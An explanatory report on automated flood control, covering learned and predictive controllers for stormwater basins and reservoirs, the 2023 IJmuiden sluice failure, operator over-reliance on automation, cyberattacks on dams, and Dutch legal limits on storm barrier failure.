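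Reinforcement learning moves most of the calculation into training. The controller, often a neural network, tries out releases in thousands of simulated storms and receives a reward after each step, typically the negative of the cost. It learns to estimate the long-term value of each action:

value = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here rₖ is the reward k hours later, and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later rewards. Suppose an early release carries a penalty of 100 for lost water but would prevent a spill of 2,000 cubic metres five hours later. With γ at 0.99, the spill counts as 1,902, so the controller opens the valve. With γ at 0.5, it counts as about 62, so the controller keeps the valve shut.

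### A basin that needs two hours' notice

Suppose a basin can hold 10,000 cubic metres, already holds 6,000 and can release 1,000 an hour through a valve. A storm will bring 2,500 cubic metres an hour for four hours. If the valve opens fully when the storm starts, the basin gains 1,500 cubic metres an hour, or 6,000 in all. That would bring it to 12,000, so 2,000 spill. Opening the valve two hours earlier lowers the basin to 4,000 first, and the storm then fills it exactly to the top.

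The fixed rule that opens the valve at 7,000 cubic metres does worse. The basin takes 24 minutes to reach that volume with the valve shut, and 2,400 cubic metres eventually spill. Lowering the trigger to 4,000 cubic metres would prevent the spill, but the basin could then never store more than that in dry weather.

Model predictive control releases water early without a special rule if its planning horizon is long enough. Two hours before the storm, a plan covering less than 4 hours and 40 minutes ends before the basin is full, so it includes no spill that an early release would prevent.

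The forecast also has to be right. If the forecast is 1,200 cubic metres an hour, the controller calculates a peak of 6,800 cubic metres and doesn't release water early. New measurements reveal the error soon after the storm starts, but the valve can't pass more than 1,000 cubic metres an hour, so 2,000 still spill. The spill could be larger with a controller designed to keep the downstream flow low. It might release only 200 cubic metres in the first hour, which is enough for the predicted storm, and 2,800 would then spill. A learned controller that relied on the same forecast could make the same mistake.

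One remedy is to plan for a range of storms. *A characteristic function framework for chance constraint programming* (2026) applies model predictive control to a simulated system of three linked lakes with random rainfall. Chance constraints require the water level to stay within its limits with a chosen probability, such as 95%. Planning this way leads to more unnecessary releases, which may do almost no harm in a drainage basin but waste drinking water in a reservoir.

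### Reinforcement learning in simulated drains

In 2020 Abhiram Mullapudi and colleagues at the University of Michigan published what they believed was the first test of deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks, on a stormwater system. They simulated 11 linked basins in Ann Arbor. In a test on a single basin, the controller earned one point for keeping the flow below a limit, lost one for exceeding it, and lost more if the basin overflowed. Trained with this simple reward, it kept abruptly opening and closing the valve. A more detailed reward stopped this, but the resulting controller left the valve 54% open for the whole storm, which a person could have set beforehand.

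The team then trained a controller for three basins on one 25-year storm and tested it on 70 storms of other sizes and lengths. The controller kept levels and flows closer to their targets than the uncontrolled system did, especially in larger storms. In the training storm, however, it controlled the system almost entirely with one valve. A much simpler method, which fills all basins to the same proportion of their capacity, outperformed it.

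Bowes and colleagues (2021), in *Flood mitigation in coastal urban catchments using real-time stormwater infrastructure control*, simulated two ponds that drained to a tidal coast. Their learned controller reduced flooding by 32% compared with uncontrolled ponds and by 19% compared with fixed rules. Model predictive control did about 3% better, but the learned controller ran 88 times faster, which matters when a network has dozens of valves and the next decision is due in minutes.

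These percentages depend heavily on the comparison used. *Mitigation of Flooding in Stormwater Systems Utilizing Imperfect Forecasting and Sensor Data* (2020) describes controllers that cut flood volume by an average of 70.5% in simulations of Norfolk, Virginia, compared with a system with no active control. Huang, Wang and Dong, in *Dimensions of superiority* (2025), used a harder standard, conventional real-time control, and found average reductions in flooding and overflow risks of 15% to 44%.

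### Two simulated controllers from 2026

*Safe and Near-Optimal Gate Control* (Kristjansen, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) applied reinforcement learning to Ringkøbing Fjord, a Danish inlet of 290 square kilometres behind 14 sea gates that people now operate. Every ten minutes, the simulated controller opens none, one or all of the gates. It has to keep the water level between 0 and 25 centimetres above the Danish reference level and also let fish and boats through. Forecasts arrive every six hours, and the software takes about an hour to learn a new strategy from each one. Each strategy is a decision tree, which an engineer can read more easily than a neural network.

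In three periods of three days each, the learned controllers kept the fjord within its safe range 100% of the time, while a rule based on the operators' guidelines did so 63% to 82% of the time. The rule's breaches were small, at most 2 centimetres in any period. In normal conditions the fjord was outside the range 37% of the time under the rule, but only by about a millimetre, because the rule let it drain to the lower limit and hover there. Stopping the outflow slightly earlier might have prevented most of the breaches in normal and low water. The rule also had no access to the forecast, so the test can't separate the benefit of learning from the benefit of looking ahead. The learned controllers moved the gates more often, about 40 times compared with 26 in normal conditions, which adds wear.

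In *From Rule-based to Agentic*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) replaced the trained controller with two language-model agents. One converts official weather warnings into a structured rainfall forecast. The other combines the forecast with sewer measurements and written operating experience, and recommends which of seven pumps to start. The researchers tested the agents on a simulated sewer network in eastern China, using ten real storms from 2015 and 2016.

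Over the ten storms, flooding and sewer overflows totalled 1.17 million cubic metres with the existing water-level rules, 264,000 with the agents and 172,000 with model predictive control. The model predictive control result is a benchmark rather than a practical alternative, because the controller had perfect rainfall forecasts and knew the water level everywhere in the network. It also needed more than 1,000 seconds for each decision but had to make one every 600 seconds.

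Much of the agents' gain may come from the warnings, because the existing rules start the pumps only after the storage tanks begin to fill, whereas the agents can start them before the rain. A written rule that started the pumps on each warning would have been a useful comparison. The amount of flooding also changed when Tian and colleagues replaced words in the agents' instructions with synonyms. Even for the steadiest model, the standard deviation was 4.8% of the average performance.

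### What has worked outside a simulation

South Bend, Indiana, has some of the best-known results from a working drainage system. Its old sewers carry rain and sewage in the same pipes and overflow into the river when they fill. The US environmental regulator, EPA, says the city uses sensors and actuators to allocate spare pipe capacity in real time, much like a commodities market, so that parts of the network that are filling can use room that other parts don't need. According to GX Contractor's *Project Profile*, the system has 152 monitoring sites and 13 automated gates and valves, and operators can take control at any time.

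Overflow volume fell by more than 70%, or roughly a billion gallons a year. Xylem, the technology supplier, gives a later figure of 80%. These are before-and-after figures, so they may include the effect of better sewer cleaning, which the sensor data also made possible. They measure sewage reaching the river, not street flooding. The software acts without waiting for approval, but it appears to follow a trading procedure that engineers designed.

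Mullapudi's group has also operated real valves in Ann Arbor, releasing stored water in half-hour pulses that spread out and merged as they travelled 6 kilometres downstream. The flow at the outlet stayed close to the target of 0.04 cubic metres per second. The researchers had worked out the timing from earlier releases, without reinforcement learning, and did not test how the valves would respond during a storm.

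Learned controllers have run real equipment on a much smaller scale. *Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Intelligent Water Level Control* describes a neural network that learned in simulation and then ran on an inexpensive circuit board connected to a small water-level rig. The water settled within 0.05 centimetres of the target level after overshooting by 16%. The test showed that the network can control hardware, but it did not include storms, debris or risk to people downstream.

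*Combined Particle Swarm Optimization and Reinforcement Learning for Water Level Control* (Niculescu-Faida and Popescu, 2025) uses learning to tune an ordinary gate controller and reports that it prevented floods at a dam in Romania. The reservoir's water level, starting at 68 metres with an inflow of 187 cubic metres per second, reportedly settled in under 1.8 minutes. However, the model gives the reservoir an area of only one hectare. At that size, the inflow alone would raise the water by 2 metres in 1.8 minutes, while the same rise in a lake of one square kilometre would take about three hours. The result therefore seems to reflect the behaviour of the model and is not good evidence of flood control at a real dam.

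Dutch water boards and Japanese dam operators lower water levels before forecast storms, but there is no well-documented case of a machine-learning controller doing this without human supervision. *Enhancement of urban drainage system resilience*, a review of AI in urban drainage, found that most studies were still at an early stage and few methods were in wide use.

### Reservoirs that follow the forecast

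California has changed the rules for Lake Mendocino, a large reservoir, without giving software control of it. The lake stores drinking water and also protects the Russian River valley from floods, so part of it has to stay empty for the next storm. Under the old manual, operators released water from that space even when no storm was coming. *Forecast Informed Reservoir Operations*, from CW3E, a weather research centre at the University of California San Diego, describes using forecasts to decide when to keep or release water.

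The local flood control district's *Forecast Informed Reservoir Operations* explains that the change lets operators use part of the flood space to store up to 11,650 acre-feet (about 14 million cubic metres) of water, depending on the National Weather Service's five-day streamflow forecast. If a large storm is forecast, they can release the extra water before it arrives. As in the basin example, the risk is that the forecast misses a storm and the reservoir is too full when it hits.

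The US Army Corps of Engineers, which controls flood releases at Lake Mendocino, let operators depart from the old manual under temporary permissions starting in the 2019 water year. Sonoma Water's *Officials commemorate revised water control manual for Lake Mendocino* (2025) reports that the partners signed a permanent revision on 22 October 2025, the first change to the dam's flood rules in 66 years.

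In April 2026 the reservoir held 84,000 acre-feet. An official quoted in The Ukiah Daily Journal's *Less rain, more storage* (2026) estimated that it would have held less than 68,000 under the old procedures. PreventionWeb's *New report confirms benefits of forecast-informed reservoir operations at Lake Mendocino* describes an earlier assessment that estimated total benefits of $9.4 million a year, with gains in every category assessed except hydropower. At nearby Lake Sonoma, where the permission is still temporary, the approach has increased storage by 8%, according to Sonoma Water. The storage figures don't show how many floods the new rules would prevent.

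People still make the decisions. Sonoma Water gives operators a daily range of possible reservoir levels, calculated from the National Weather Service's streamflow predictions. The service's forecasters produce those predictions by adjusting conventional models, so this is not machine-learned control either. *Forecast Informed Reservoir Operations* (Talbot and Yeates, 2026) cites an Army Corps regulation under which forecasts may be used in planning, but releases should follow observed conditions where practicable. The litigation over Australia's Wivenhoe Dam also raised the issue of whether dam engineers should act on predicted rain or wait for it to fall.

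| System | How it decides | Does software act unattended? | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Bend sewers | Trading of pipe capacity | Yes, though operators can override it | Overflow volume down more than 70% |
| Ann Arbor valves | Timed releases planned by researchers | Only to carry out the schedule | Steady flow downstream |
| Lake Mendocino | Written manual and five-day forecasts | No | About 16,000 acre-feet more water stored |
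| Small water-level rig | Neural network | Yes | Level within 0.05 cm of target |
| Romanian dam | Gate controller tuned by learning | Reportedly | Flood prevention claimed, but evidence weak |

### How a learned controller can go wrong

A controller trained to protect one basin may move the flood elsewhere. Bowes and colleagues simulated part of Norfolk's drainage and found that local rules for each basin improved water quality but increased total flooding, because the basins released water without coordination. Even small releases can cause flooding downstream if they arrive at the same time. In Ann Arbor, water from one basin took about six hours longer to reach the outlet than water from another, so releases made six hours apart could arrive together, and a reward based only on conditions in the basins would not account for the combined flow.

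The form of the penalty also affects how a controller behaves. The safety objective in *MARLIN* (2025), a learning system for networks of reservoirs, counts the time steps on which a reservoir exceeds its safe level. It gives extra weight to populated areas, but the penalty is the same for a metre above the limit as for a centimetre. If flooding is unavoidable, a controller with this objective alone could allow one hour of deep flooding to avoid two hours of shallow flooding.

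Even when the goals are sensible, someone must choose how much each one counts. When Kristjansen and colleagues varied the weight on the fjord's safe range, some controllers made boats wait more than 40 minutes. The researchers call the choice of weights political because it determines whose interests give way.

Training in a simulator adds another source of error. The Danish model treats the fjord's water surface as flat, but strong wind can make water-level readings at different places differ by 70 centimetres, almost three times the height of the safe range. It also uses average stream flows for each month, which leaves out extreme rain and sudden snowmelt. Its sea-level forecasts were the levels that actually occurred plus errors of no more than 5 millimetres, whereas Mooyaart's simulation of the Maeslant Barrier used forecast errors with a standard deviation of 20 centimetres. The learned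 controllers came within 3.5 centimetres of the fjord's limits, so they might not keep their perfect record with realistic forecasts.

Faulty sensors can make any kind of controller fail. If the level sensor in the example basin sticks at 6,000 cubic metres, the rule that opens the valve at 7,000 never acts, and 6,000 cubic metres spill. In the Norfolk study with imperfect data, the controllers' results stayed within a range of 5% whether or not the forecasts and water levels were perfect. This offers some reassurance about random noise, but noise is an easier problem than a stuck sensor because its errors partly cancel over time. The storage equation provides a simple check. If 2,500 cubic metres flow in while the valve is shut and the reading doesn't change, something is wrong with the measurements.

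A controller's response to unfamiliar storms is harder to check. Mullapudi's 70 test storms varied in size and length, but all followed one standard rainfall pattern. The Norfolk researchers kept 15 storms out of training, but took them from the same ten-year record as the other 85. Neither test shows how a controller would handle a storm far larger than any in the record.

### Limits, fallbacks and trial runs

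Engineers can put hard limits outside the learned part of a controller, so that no command can exceed them. *Gym4ReaL* (2025), a set of test problems for reinforcement learning, does this for a simulated reservoir. It uses the water level and the required minimum flow to calculate the smallest and largest permitted releases, and penalises the controller for choosing a release outside that range.

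Limits on the current action can't undo an earlier mistake. In the basin example, any release of up to 1,000 cubic metres an hour is permissible, but if the storm begins with 6,000 in storage, no permissible release prevents a spill. To avoid one, the basin must hold no more than 6,000 two hours before the storm, 5,000 an hour before and 4,000 when it starts. A shield, a separate program that blocks unsafe actions, would have to enforce these storage limits before the storm arrives. The limits depend on the largest storm that engineers assume. If they assumed an inflow of 3,000 an hour, the limit at the start of the storm would be 2,000.

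Kristjansen and colleagues built some limits into their model, such as closing all gates when the water levels on the two sides differ by more than a metre. They enforced the fjord's safe range only through a heavy penalty, and left a shield for future work. Some limits can conflict. If a reservoir is about to overtop its dam and the river below is already full, for example, the software needs a ranking of which limit to break first.

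In the system from Niculescu-Faida and Popescu, a conventional controller serves as a fallback if the learned one takes more than 50 milliseconds or produces an invalid command. This catches a crash but not a valid command that is wrong. They also rely on the gate's maximum speed of 3 centimetres per second to prevent dangerous commands, but at that speed the gate can still open by a metre in about half a minute.

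Tian and colleagues' fallback is more cautious. The existing rules control the system until an hour before the forecast rain, and the agents' advice takes effect only if rainfall is increasing or key water levels are already high. This prevents many needless changes, but it also limits early release, which needed two hours in the example basin.

A backup rule that takes over from a learned controller in the middle of a storm may act too late to prevent a spill. This could happen if the learned controller predicted dry weather and let the basin fill to 9,000 cubic metres, when the rule would have opened the valve at 7,000. *Learning-Augmented Online Control for Decarbonizing Water Infrastructures* (2025) addresses this problem in water supply by limiting the learned controller's safety risk to a set multiple of the risk under a trusted controller. *Performance-Guaranteed Reference Tracking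 With Power Directionality Constraints* (2026) takes a related approach to urban drainage, without relying on a learned policy. It first designs a simple controller, then a more complex one that is proven to improve on it, and tests the design in a detailed simulation. The guarantee holds only if the real drains satisfy the assumptions in the proof.

Before letting a controller operate any equipment, an operator can run it on live data and record its commands without carrying them out. This can expose crashes, missing inputs, rapid valve movements and responses to faulty sensors. It is less useful for measuring flood reduction, because the water levels still result from the old controller's actions. If the new controller recommends an early release and the valve stays shut, its later recommendations are based on a fuller basin than if the water had been released. Researchers can correct for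 this in a single basin with the storage equation, but for a city's sewers they need the simulator again, with any errors it contains.

The next stage is to give the controller limited authority over real equipment. Lake Mendocino's operators tested their new rules in a similar way, first on paper and then for several winters under temporary permissions that capped the extra storage. A learned controller could start with one valve, a narrow range of releases and a basin where an overflow would do little harm. Its operators would have to decide how many large storms it must handle before they widen that range, and several years may pass without a large storm.

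## Human supervision, remote control and cyberattack

When an automatic controller fails, someone has to notice the fault, understand it, decide what to do and carry it out before the water arrives. All four steps share one time budget:

time to notice + understand + decide + act < (dangerous level − present level) / rate of rise

Suppose a fault leaves a gate open when a canal is 40 centimetres below its flood level and rising 10 centimetres an hour. The supervisor has four hours to get the gate closed. If a technician needs two hours to reach the gate and close it, and the supervisor needs another hour to understand the problem and decide what to do, someone must notice the fault within an hour. Remote control lets one team run several distant structures, but if the remote link fails, a technician has to travel to the gate, which takes up part of the available time.

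### The open gates at IJmuiden

The sluice and pumping complex at IJmuiden separates the North Sea from the canals that drain much of the western Netherlands. At low tide, seven gated tubes let canal water run out to sea. The gates must close before the sea rises above the canal, which Rijkswaterstaat keeps at about 0.40 metres below NAP. In 2023 Rijkswaterstaat's operators ran the gates from Schellingwoude, on the other side of Amsterdam.

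In the early hours of 2 November 2023, the control system switched to manual operation and left all seven gates fully open, and the tide then came in, according to NL Times' *Tech failure very nearly caused massive flood in Amsterdam city center* (2024). The timeline below combines that account with the local water board's review, *Evaluatie hoogwater 2 november 2023* (Waterschap Amstel, Gooi en Vecht).

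| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 3:52 | The controls switch to manual with the gates open |
| 5:00 | Water board staff see an unusual rise in the canal |
| 5:45 | Rijkswaterstaat's operators see the high water and the manual setting |
| 6:06 | The water board contacts Rijkswaterstaat |
| 6:20 | The water board orders the closure of the barriers around Amsterdam |
| 7:24 | A technician has closed the sea gates by hand |
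| 9:00–9:30 | The last of the Amsterdam barriers close |

The gates closed 212 minutes after the fault, and the operators took 113 of those minutes to notice the problem. An alarm at IJmuiden should have sounded but didn't. The water board's staff saw the water rising earlier, partly by luck. They were watching the level because one of their own pumping stations could cut out if the water fell too low.

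The cause of the high water was hard to recognise because Storm Ciarán was a plausible explanation. NL Times reports that the operators blamed the storm and didn't connect the rise with the manual setting until a water board employee pointed to the open gates. heise online's *Remote control failed* instead reports that they recognised a malfunction at 5:45 and immediately sent a technician. The water board's record of a call at 6:06 fits the NL Times account better but doesn't prove it.

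A rough calculation could have cast doubt on the storm explanation. STOWA's *Kennissessie boezemsysteem* (2024), a set of slides from the Dutch water boards' research foundation, puts the flow through the seven tubes at 800 cubic metres per second. The connected canals and rivers cover about 39 square kilometres, so this would raise them 7.4 centimetres an hour. The canal was about 20 centimetres above normal at 5:45 and 32 centimetres above it at 7:24, a rise of 7 centimetres an hour. Wind mostly pushes water from one end of a canal to the other, and to cause this rise, rain would have had to supply three times as much water as the IJmuiden pumps can remove.

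The water board's staff decided quickly because they departed from their protocol, ordering crews to close the barriers half an hour before formally declaring a higher emergency level. Those involved thought that following the protocol might have delayed the closure.

**Acting** took more than an hour, including the technician's journey. If an alarm had prompted the same response at 4:00, the gates would have closed at about 5:40, and the canal would have risen about 20 centimetres instead of 32.

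The water peaked at 0.13 metres below NAP. According to STOWA, if it had risen a few centimetres higher, it would have entered the sewers and, from there, toilets, showers and kitchens. In one waterside district it rose above the window frames of homes built with watertight windows.

Amsterdam probably stayed dry because the sea gates closed, although NL Times credits the barriers around the city with preventing a disaster. The last of those barriers closed more than an hour and a half after the sea gates, and the reported peak was the same in the city's canals as in the North Sea Canal. The barriers would have mattered much more if the technician had failed.

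*Flood Analysis of a Water System after Failure of a Spill-Lock Complex* (Zeelenberg, 2025) simulated the effects a longer delay could have had in eight storms. The table gives the highest water level in Amsterdam. Time is measured from when the sea rises above the canal.

| Gates open for | Highest level, metres relative to NAP | Estimated damage |
|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | −0.04 to +0.02 | €13 million to €105 million |
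| 6 hours | +0.15 to +0.39 | €0.4 billion to €1.4 billion |
| 12 hours | +0.15 to +0.86 | €0.4 billion to €4.9 billion |

Zeelenberg thinks the damage figures are too high because they come from a study of longer-lasting high water. Zeelenberg also considers 12 hours very unlikely, since staff can let the gates drop under their own weight. Even so, three more hours could turn minor flooding into a very expensive flood.

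The official safety assessment treated a failure to close these gates as negligible. Zeelenberg estimates the chance that all seven stay open at 1.8% a year, or about once in 55 years. The failure rate behind that estimate comes from another Dutch sluice complex, so the estimate is rough.

### Causes and repairs

Rijkswaterstaat's *Evaluatie incident spuikokers Spui- en Gemaalcomplex IJmuiden 2 november 2023* (2024) presents four investigations, two of which looked for the causes. According to heise online, deferred maintenance and changes to the software could have triggered the fault, but the investigators did not find the exact cause. Rijkswaterstaat therefore can't be sure it has removed the cause.

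The agency's changes mostly shorten the response time. It moved the operators to IJmuiden, gave them extra training, stationed a contractor there around the clock and added a sound and light alarm triggered by rising water. People on site have much less far to travel, but they still have to notice the fault. Zeelenberg suggests putting flow sensors in the tubes to confirm that the gates have closed. These would detect incoming water before the canal had risen noticeably.

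The complex, which protects four million people, will keep its old equipment for years. In January 2026 the Dutch infrastructure minister told parliament that the controls were outdated and that the chance of failure would increase (Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat, *Brief van de minister van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat*, 2026). A new pumping station would take at least ten years and cost roughly €1.4 billion to €2.3 billion, and the government had not yet decided to build it.

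### Why supervisors miss faults and lose skills

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation can make an operator's remaining work harder. Designers automate the routine tasks and leave a person to watch the system and take over when it fails. But people are bad at watching for rare events, and Bainbridge cited research showing that even motivated observers lose concentration after about half an hour. An automatic alarm helps, but then someone has to notice if the alarm stops working, the problem that arose at IJmuiden.

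Taking over from an automatic system is also difficult, because manual skills fade without practice and an operator who has only been watching has to work out the state of the system before acting. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable automatic systems may need the most operator training, because their operators get the least practice.

Later research supports both concerns. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assess mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced were right 82% and 46% of the time, so experience reduced over-reliance but didn't eliminate it.

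Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator in 2014. The pilots could still fly by hand fairly well after years of using automation, but they had more trouble keeping track of their position and recognising failed instruments. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported that doctors at four Polish centres found precancerous growths in 28% of colonoscopies done without AI before the centres introduced it, and in 22% of those done without AI afterwards. The study was observational, so other changes at the centres could explain some of the drop.

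Cockpits and hospitals are too different from a sluice control room for these percentages to apply there. But the pilots' results resemble what happened at IJmuiden, where staff could still close the gates by hand but were slow to work out why the water was rising. Drills should therefore include misleading displays and alarms that fail to sound, as well as practice at moving the gates.

In 1977 the American meteorologist Leonard Snellman warned of "meteorological cancer", in which forecasters pass on computer output and stop analysing the weather themselves. If river forecasters did the same, their corrections to the models could become less useful. They could keep the skill by writing their own forecasts for some storms before they see the model's.

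Waterway managers in the Netherlands have raised the concern that designers of movable structures take too little account of the people who operate them. Platform WOW's *Human Factors Bedientaak* describes plans to test such designs, but it doesn't measure how often operators miss a fault.

### Attacks on dams and waterworks

Operational technology is the computers and networks that run physical equipment such as pumps, valves and gates. An intruder who gains control of it can deliberately cause the kind of failure that happened by accident at IJmuiden.

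In April 2025 intruders fully opened a valve at the Risevatnet dam in Bremanger, western Norway. It stayed open for four hours and released 497 litres per second more than the required minimum flow, according to WaterISAC's *Threat Actors' Breach of Norwegian Dam Cause Valve to Open* (2025). The extra water came to about 7,200 cubic metres, the same volume that came in every nine seconds at IJmuiden.

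The river was well below flood level, and Water Power Magazine reports no injuries or damage. The dam mainly serves fish farming. *Hackers Breach Norwegian Dam, Open Water Valves for 4 Hours* (ThaiCERT, 2025) reports that its owner noticed the problem on 7 April and told the authorities three days later. In August, according to The Record, Norway's security service publicly blamed pro-Russian hackers and said that such operations aim to spread fear. *Norway spy chief blames Russian hackers for hijacking dam* (Whittaker, 2025) reports that the Russian embassy denied involvement.

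The attack did no physical harm because the valve was small and the river had room. Another dam could have a larger valve or a fuller river. DNV's *Safeguarding society’s digital backbone* describes an attack that did cause damage, at a Danish waterworks, where attackers changed the water pressure, burst pipes and left hundreds of homes without water.

AI may make cyberattacks easier to carry out. In *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* (2025), the UK's National Cyber Security Centre forecast that AI would make cyber threats more frequent and intense. In May 2024 the FBI warned that criminals were using AI to write more convincing phishing messages, which trick people into giving away sensitive information such as passwords. An intruder could use a stolen password to get into a control panel.

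Easier attacks probably matter most for small operators. A drainage board with a few remotely controlled pumps may once have been too minor for anyone to bother attacking, but that protection weakens when software can search for targets with little effort. The basic defences are unique, strong passwords, a second login step, prompt software updates and control panels that can't be reached from the public internet. A small board can afford most of these.

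### False measurements

An intruder could also falsify the measurements behind a forecast or a closing rule without touching the gates. A false gauge reading would mislead a model that starts from the latest measured flow. It wouldn't affect Google's version 2, but false weather data could.

We can learn little about this threat from tests with random noise, because an attacker can push every reading in the same direction during a storm.

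Suppose a barrier closes when the measured level reaches 3.00 metres, and its three gauges should all read about 3.10. Two show 3.08 and 3.12, but the third falsely shows 2.20. A rule based on the average, 2.80, would leave the barrier open, while one based on the median, 3.08, would close it. The median offers no protection, however, if all three gauges send their readings through one compromised computer, which is a form of common-cause failure.

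Physical checks that can expose a stuck sensor can also help defend against cyberattacks. If sensors show the gates closed while the canal rises 7 centimetres an hour in dry weather, at least one of those measurements is wrong. In 2018 Riccardo Taormina and colleagues published the results of a contest to detect attacks on a simulated drinking water network. In some of the attacks, the attackers hid their actions with false readings. The winning method compared the reported data with a hydraulic simulation of the network.

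Such checks would be less precise on a river, where much of the inflow is unmeasured. A model of a closed pipe network can predict pressures closely, but a river forecast may be off by 20% without any tampering. Manipulation small enough to fall within that margin could go unnoticed, although it would do less harm than a large one.

### Comparing the protections

| Protection | Where it helps most | Main weakness |
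|---|---|---|
| Independent alarm | Noticing a fault or an attack | It can fail silently |
| Local manual control | Acting when the remote link or software fails | It needs people, access and maintained equipment |
| Separated networks | Keeping intruders out | They don't prevent ordinary faults |
| Defined safe state | Acting before anyone arrives | The safe position can change with the water levels |

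An alarm is independent only if it has its own sensor, power supply and way of reaching people. If it depends on the controller's report that the gates are closed, the same fault can stop both the controller and the alarm. Staff also need to test the alarm regularly by creating the condition it should detect, because a silent alarm looks the same whether it is working or broken.

Local manual control worked when it was needed at IJmuiden, but the Amsterdam barriers show how badly it can deteriorate. Nobody had closed all of them for 20 years, and crews found rotten wood and damaged concrete. The barriers were designed to close before the water rose, but workers had to close them in a strong current, which snapped a chain and tore a capstan, the winch that moves the gates, from its foundation. They still finished in less than three hours, half the time allowed in the plan.

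Separating the control network from office computers and the internet would make an attack like the one in Norway much harder. Complete separation is rarely practical for a barrier that needs weather forecasts, but equipment that passes data in only one direction can let forecasts in without letting anyone log in from outside, although the forecasts could still be false. Separation also prevents engineers from fixing faults remotely, so more staff need to be nearby.

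### Government principles for AI in operational technology

On 3 December 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and agencies from six other countries, including the Netherlands and the UK, issued *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, joint advice on adding AI to equipment that controls physical processes. Its four principles are that operators should understand the risks of AI, consider whether they have a good reason to use it, set up governance and testing, and build in human oversight and failsafes.

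One risk CISA names is that a model of the process drifts over time. For example, a learned pump controller might be accurate when its drains are clean but release water too late after silt has reduced their capacity. Regularly comparing its predictions with measured water levels would reveal the change if the sensors are reliable.

AI could also bypass a safety process. At a barrier like the Maeslant, for example, it could order a gate out of its dock while the dock door is still shut. A separate interlock, a device that physically or electrically blocks that movement, would stop the command whether it came from a learned controller, an operator or an intruder.

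The principles apply to all kinds of industrial equipment, so they can't specify what a failsafe should do at a particular gate. Many machines can be made safe by stopping them, but a stopped flood gate may be open, closed or somewhere in between, and any of these positions can cause a flood.

### Why a gate has no single safe position

| Structure | Danger if it stays open | Danger if it stays closed |
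|---|---|---|
| Sluice at IJmuiden | The sea flows in at high tide | Rainwater builds up behind the gates |
| Barrier across a river mouth | A storm surge enters | River water builds up inside |
| Outlet valve at a dam | The river below floods | The reservoir overfills |

When the controls failed at IJmuiden, the gates stayed where they were. Their position had been right shortly before, when the canal was draining, but it became dangerous as the tide rose.

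Closed gates would usually have been the better default. With the gates open and 800 cubic metres per second flowing in, the canals would rise from 0.40 metres below NAP to NAP in about five and a half hours. With the gates closed, the same rise would take about 17 hours, even if every pump at IJmuiden had failed and the surrounding land was draining 260 cubic metres per second into the canals, as much as those pumps can remove. Water boards could extend that time by switching off their own pumps.

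A better rule would be to close the gates whenever the sea is higher than the canal. A small local device with two level sensors could apply it without the main control system. Gravity could lower the gates without electricity but couldn't raise them again, so in prolonged rain the canals would depend on the pumps. The minister said in 2026 that four of these had reached the end of their life.

The safe position for a barrier's gates at a river mouth can change within one night. Four and a half hours after the Maeslant Barrier's gates reached the bottom in December 2023, the river behind them was higher than the sea. If the controls had failed then, leaving the gates down would have trapped the Rhine's water behind them.

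The default position also matters when operators respond to an attack. If attackers have fully opened a valve that is designed to hold its position when it loses its signal, disconnecting it from the network will leave it open until someone reaches it. If the valve is designed to close instead, disconnecting it stops the release, but an ordinary network failure during a flood would also close it and could overfill the reservoir.

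## Safety rules and standards for automated flood control

Regulators can limit how often a barrier may fail, or they can prescribe how engineers build and supervise the system that controls it. Dutch law sets failure limits for several storm surge barriers. Most rules on software and AI take the second approach, and few of them mention floods.

### The Dutch limits on failure to close

By law, the Maeslant Barrier may fail in at most 1 of every 100 closures and the nearby Hartel Barrier in at most 1 of every 10, according to Adviescollege ICT-toetsing. These are limits on the probability of failure on demand, because the legal text, quoted in Rijkswaterstaat's *Evaluatie Voorliggende Keringen* (2026), applies them each time a closure is necessary.

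Engineers who assess the dikes behind these barriers use the failure limits to calculate extreme water levels. If the Maeslant Barrier failed more often than the law allows, some dikes around Rotterdam could be too low to meet their own legal standards. A fixed limit also separates the duties of the barrier's manager from those of the managers of the dikes behind it.

The Hartel limit is looser because a stricter one would achieve little. *Aandachtspuntenlijst normering voorliggende keringen* (2023), a memo from the Dutch water research institute Deltares, reports that reducing the failure rate below 1 in 10 would lower inland design water levels by less than 10 centimetres. It also asks whether the barrier, which is expensive to maintain, still needs a flood-defence role.

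The limit on the Maeslant barrier's failure probability partly reflects what engineers thought the barrier could achieve. *Achterlandstudie Maeslantkering* (2006) started from an analysis that put this probability at no more than 1 in 100 for the coming storm season. A decree in Staatscourant (2025) tightens the limit for the Hollandsche IJssel barrier from 1 in 200 to 1 in 1,500 and is planned to take effect on 1 January 2026.

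Dams and barriers of this kind also have a yearly limit, which covers failures such as a breach. Its starting point was that their failure should add no more than a tenth to the flood probability allowed for the dikes behind them:

maximum yearly failure probability = allowed yearly flood probability / (10 × chance of a flood if the dam fails)

For the Afsluitdijk, the 32-kilometre dam that closes off the IJsselmeer, the allowed flood probability was 1 in 10,000 and the assumed chance of a flood after a breach was 1 in 30. This gives an allowed failure probability of 1 in 3,333, which officials rounded to a legal limit of 1 in 3,000. The 1 in 30 is a rough estimate that Deltares considers very conservative. If the true chance were 1 in 300, the formula would allow the dam to fail ten times as often.

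The law sets no limit on failure to open, which can also cause a flood. Where this matters, Rijkswaterstaat recommends adding measurable requirements for opening to the assessments. A "substantial" rise in load on the dikes behind a barrier counts as a failure under the yearly limit, but the law does not define "substantial". Assessors have treated a rise of about 1 centimetre as negligible, but they accepted up to 65 centimetres at Ramspol.

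It is also unclear whether the closure limit applies during summer maintenance. The legal wording makes no exception for summer, but Deltares notes that a barrier may not meet the limit while crews are working on it or when no closing team is available.

### Who checks the limits, and what follows a breach

Rijkswaterstaat does much of the checking of its storm surge barriers itself. It calculates their failure probability from fault trees twice a year, and the results of a formal assessment go to parliament every 12 years. IPLO's *Draaiboek LBO 2*, a government manual for these assessments, confirms that each manager monitors its own defences. The Human Environment and Transport Inspectorate supervises the managers, but it can't check the failure probability by counting failed closures either, so an inspector who doubts the official figure has to examine the same fault tree.

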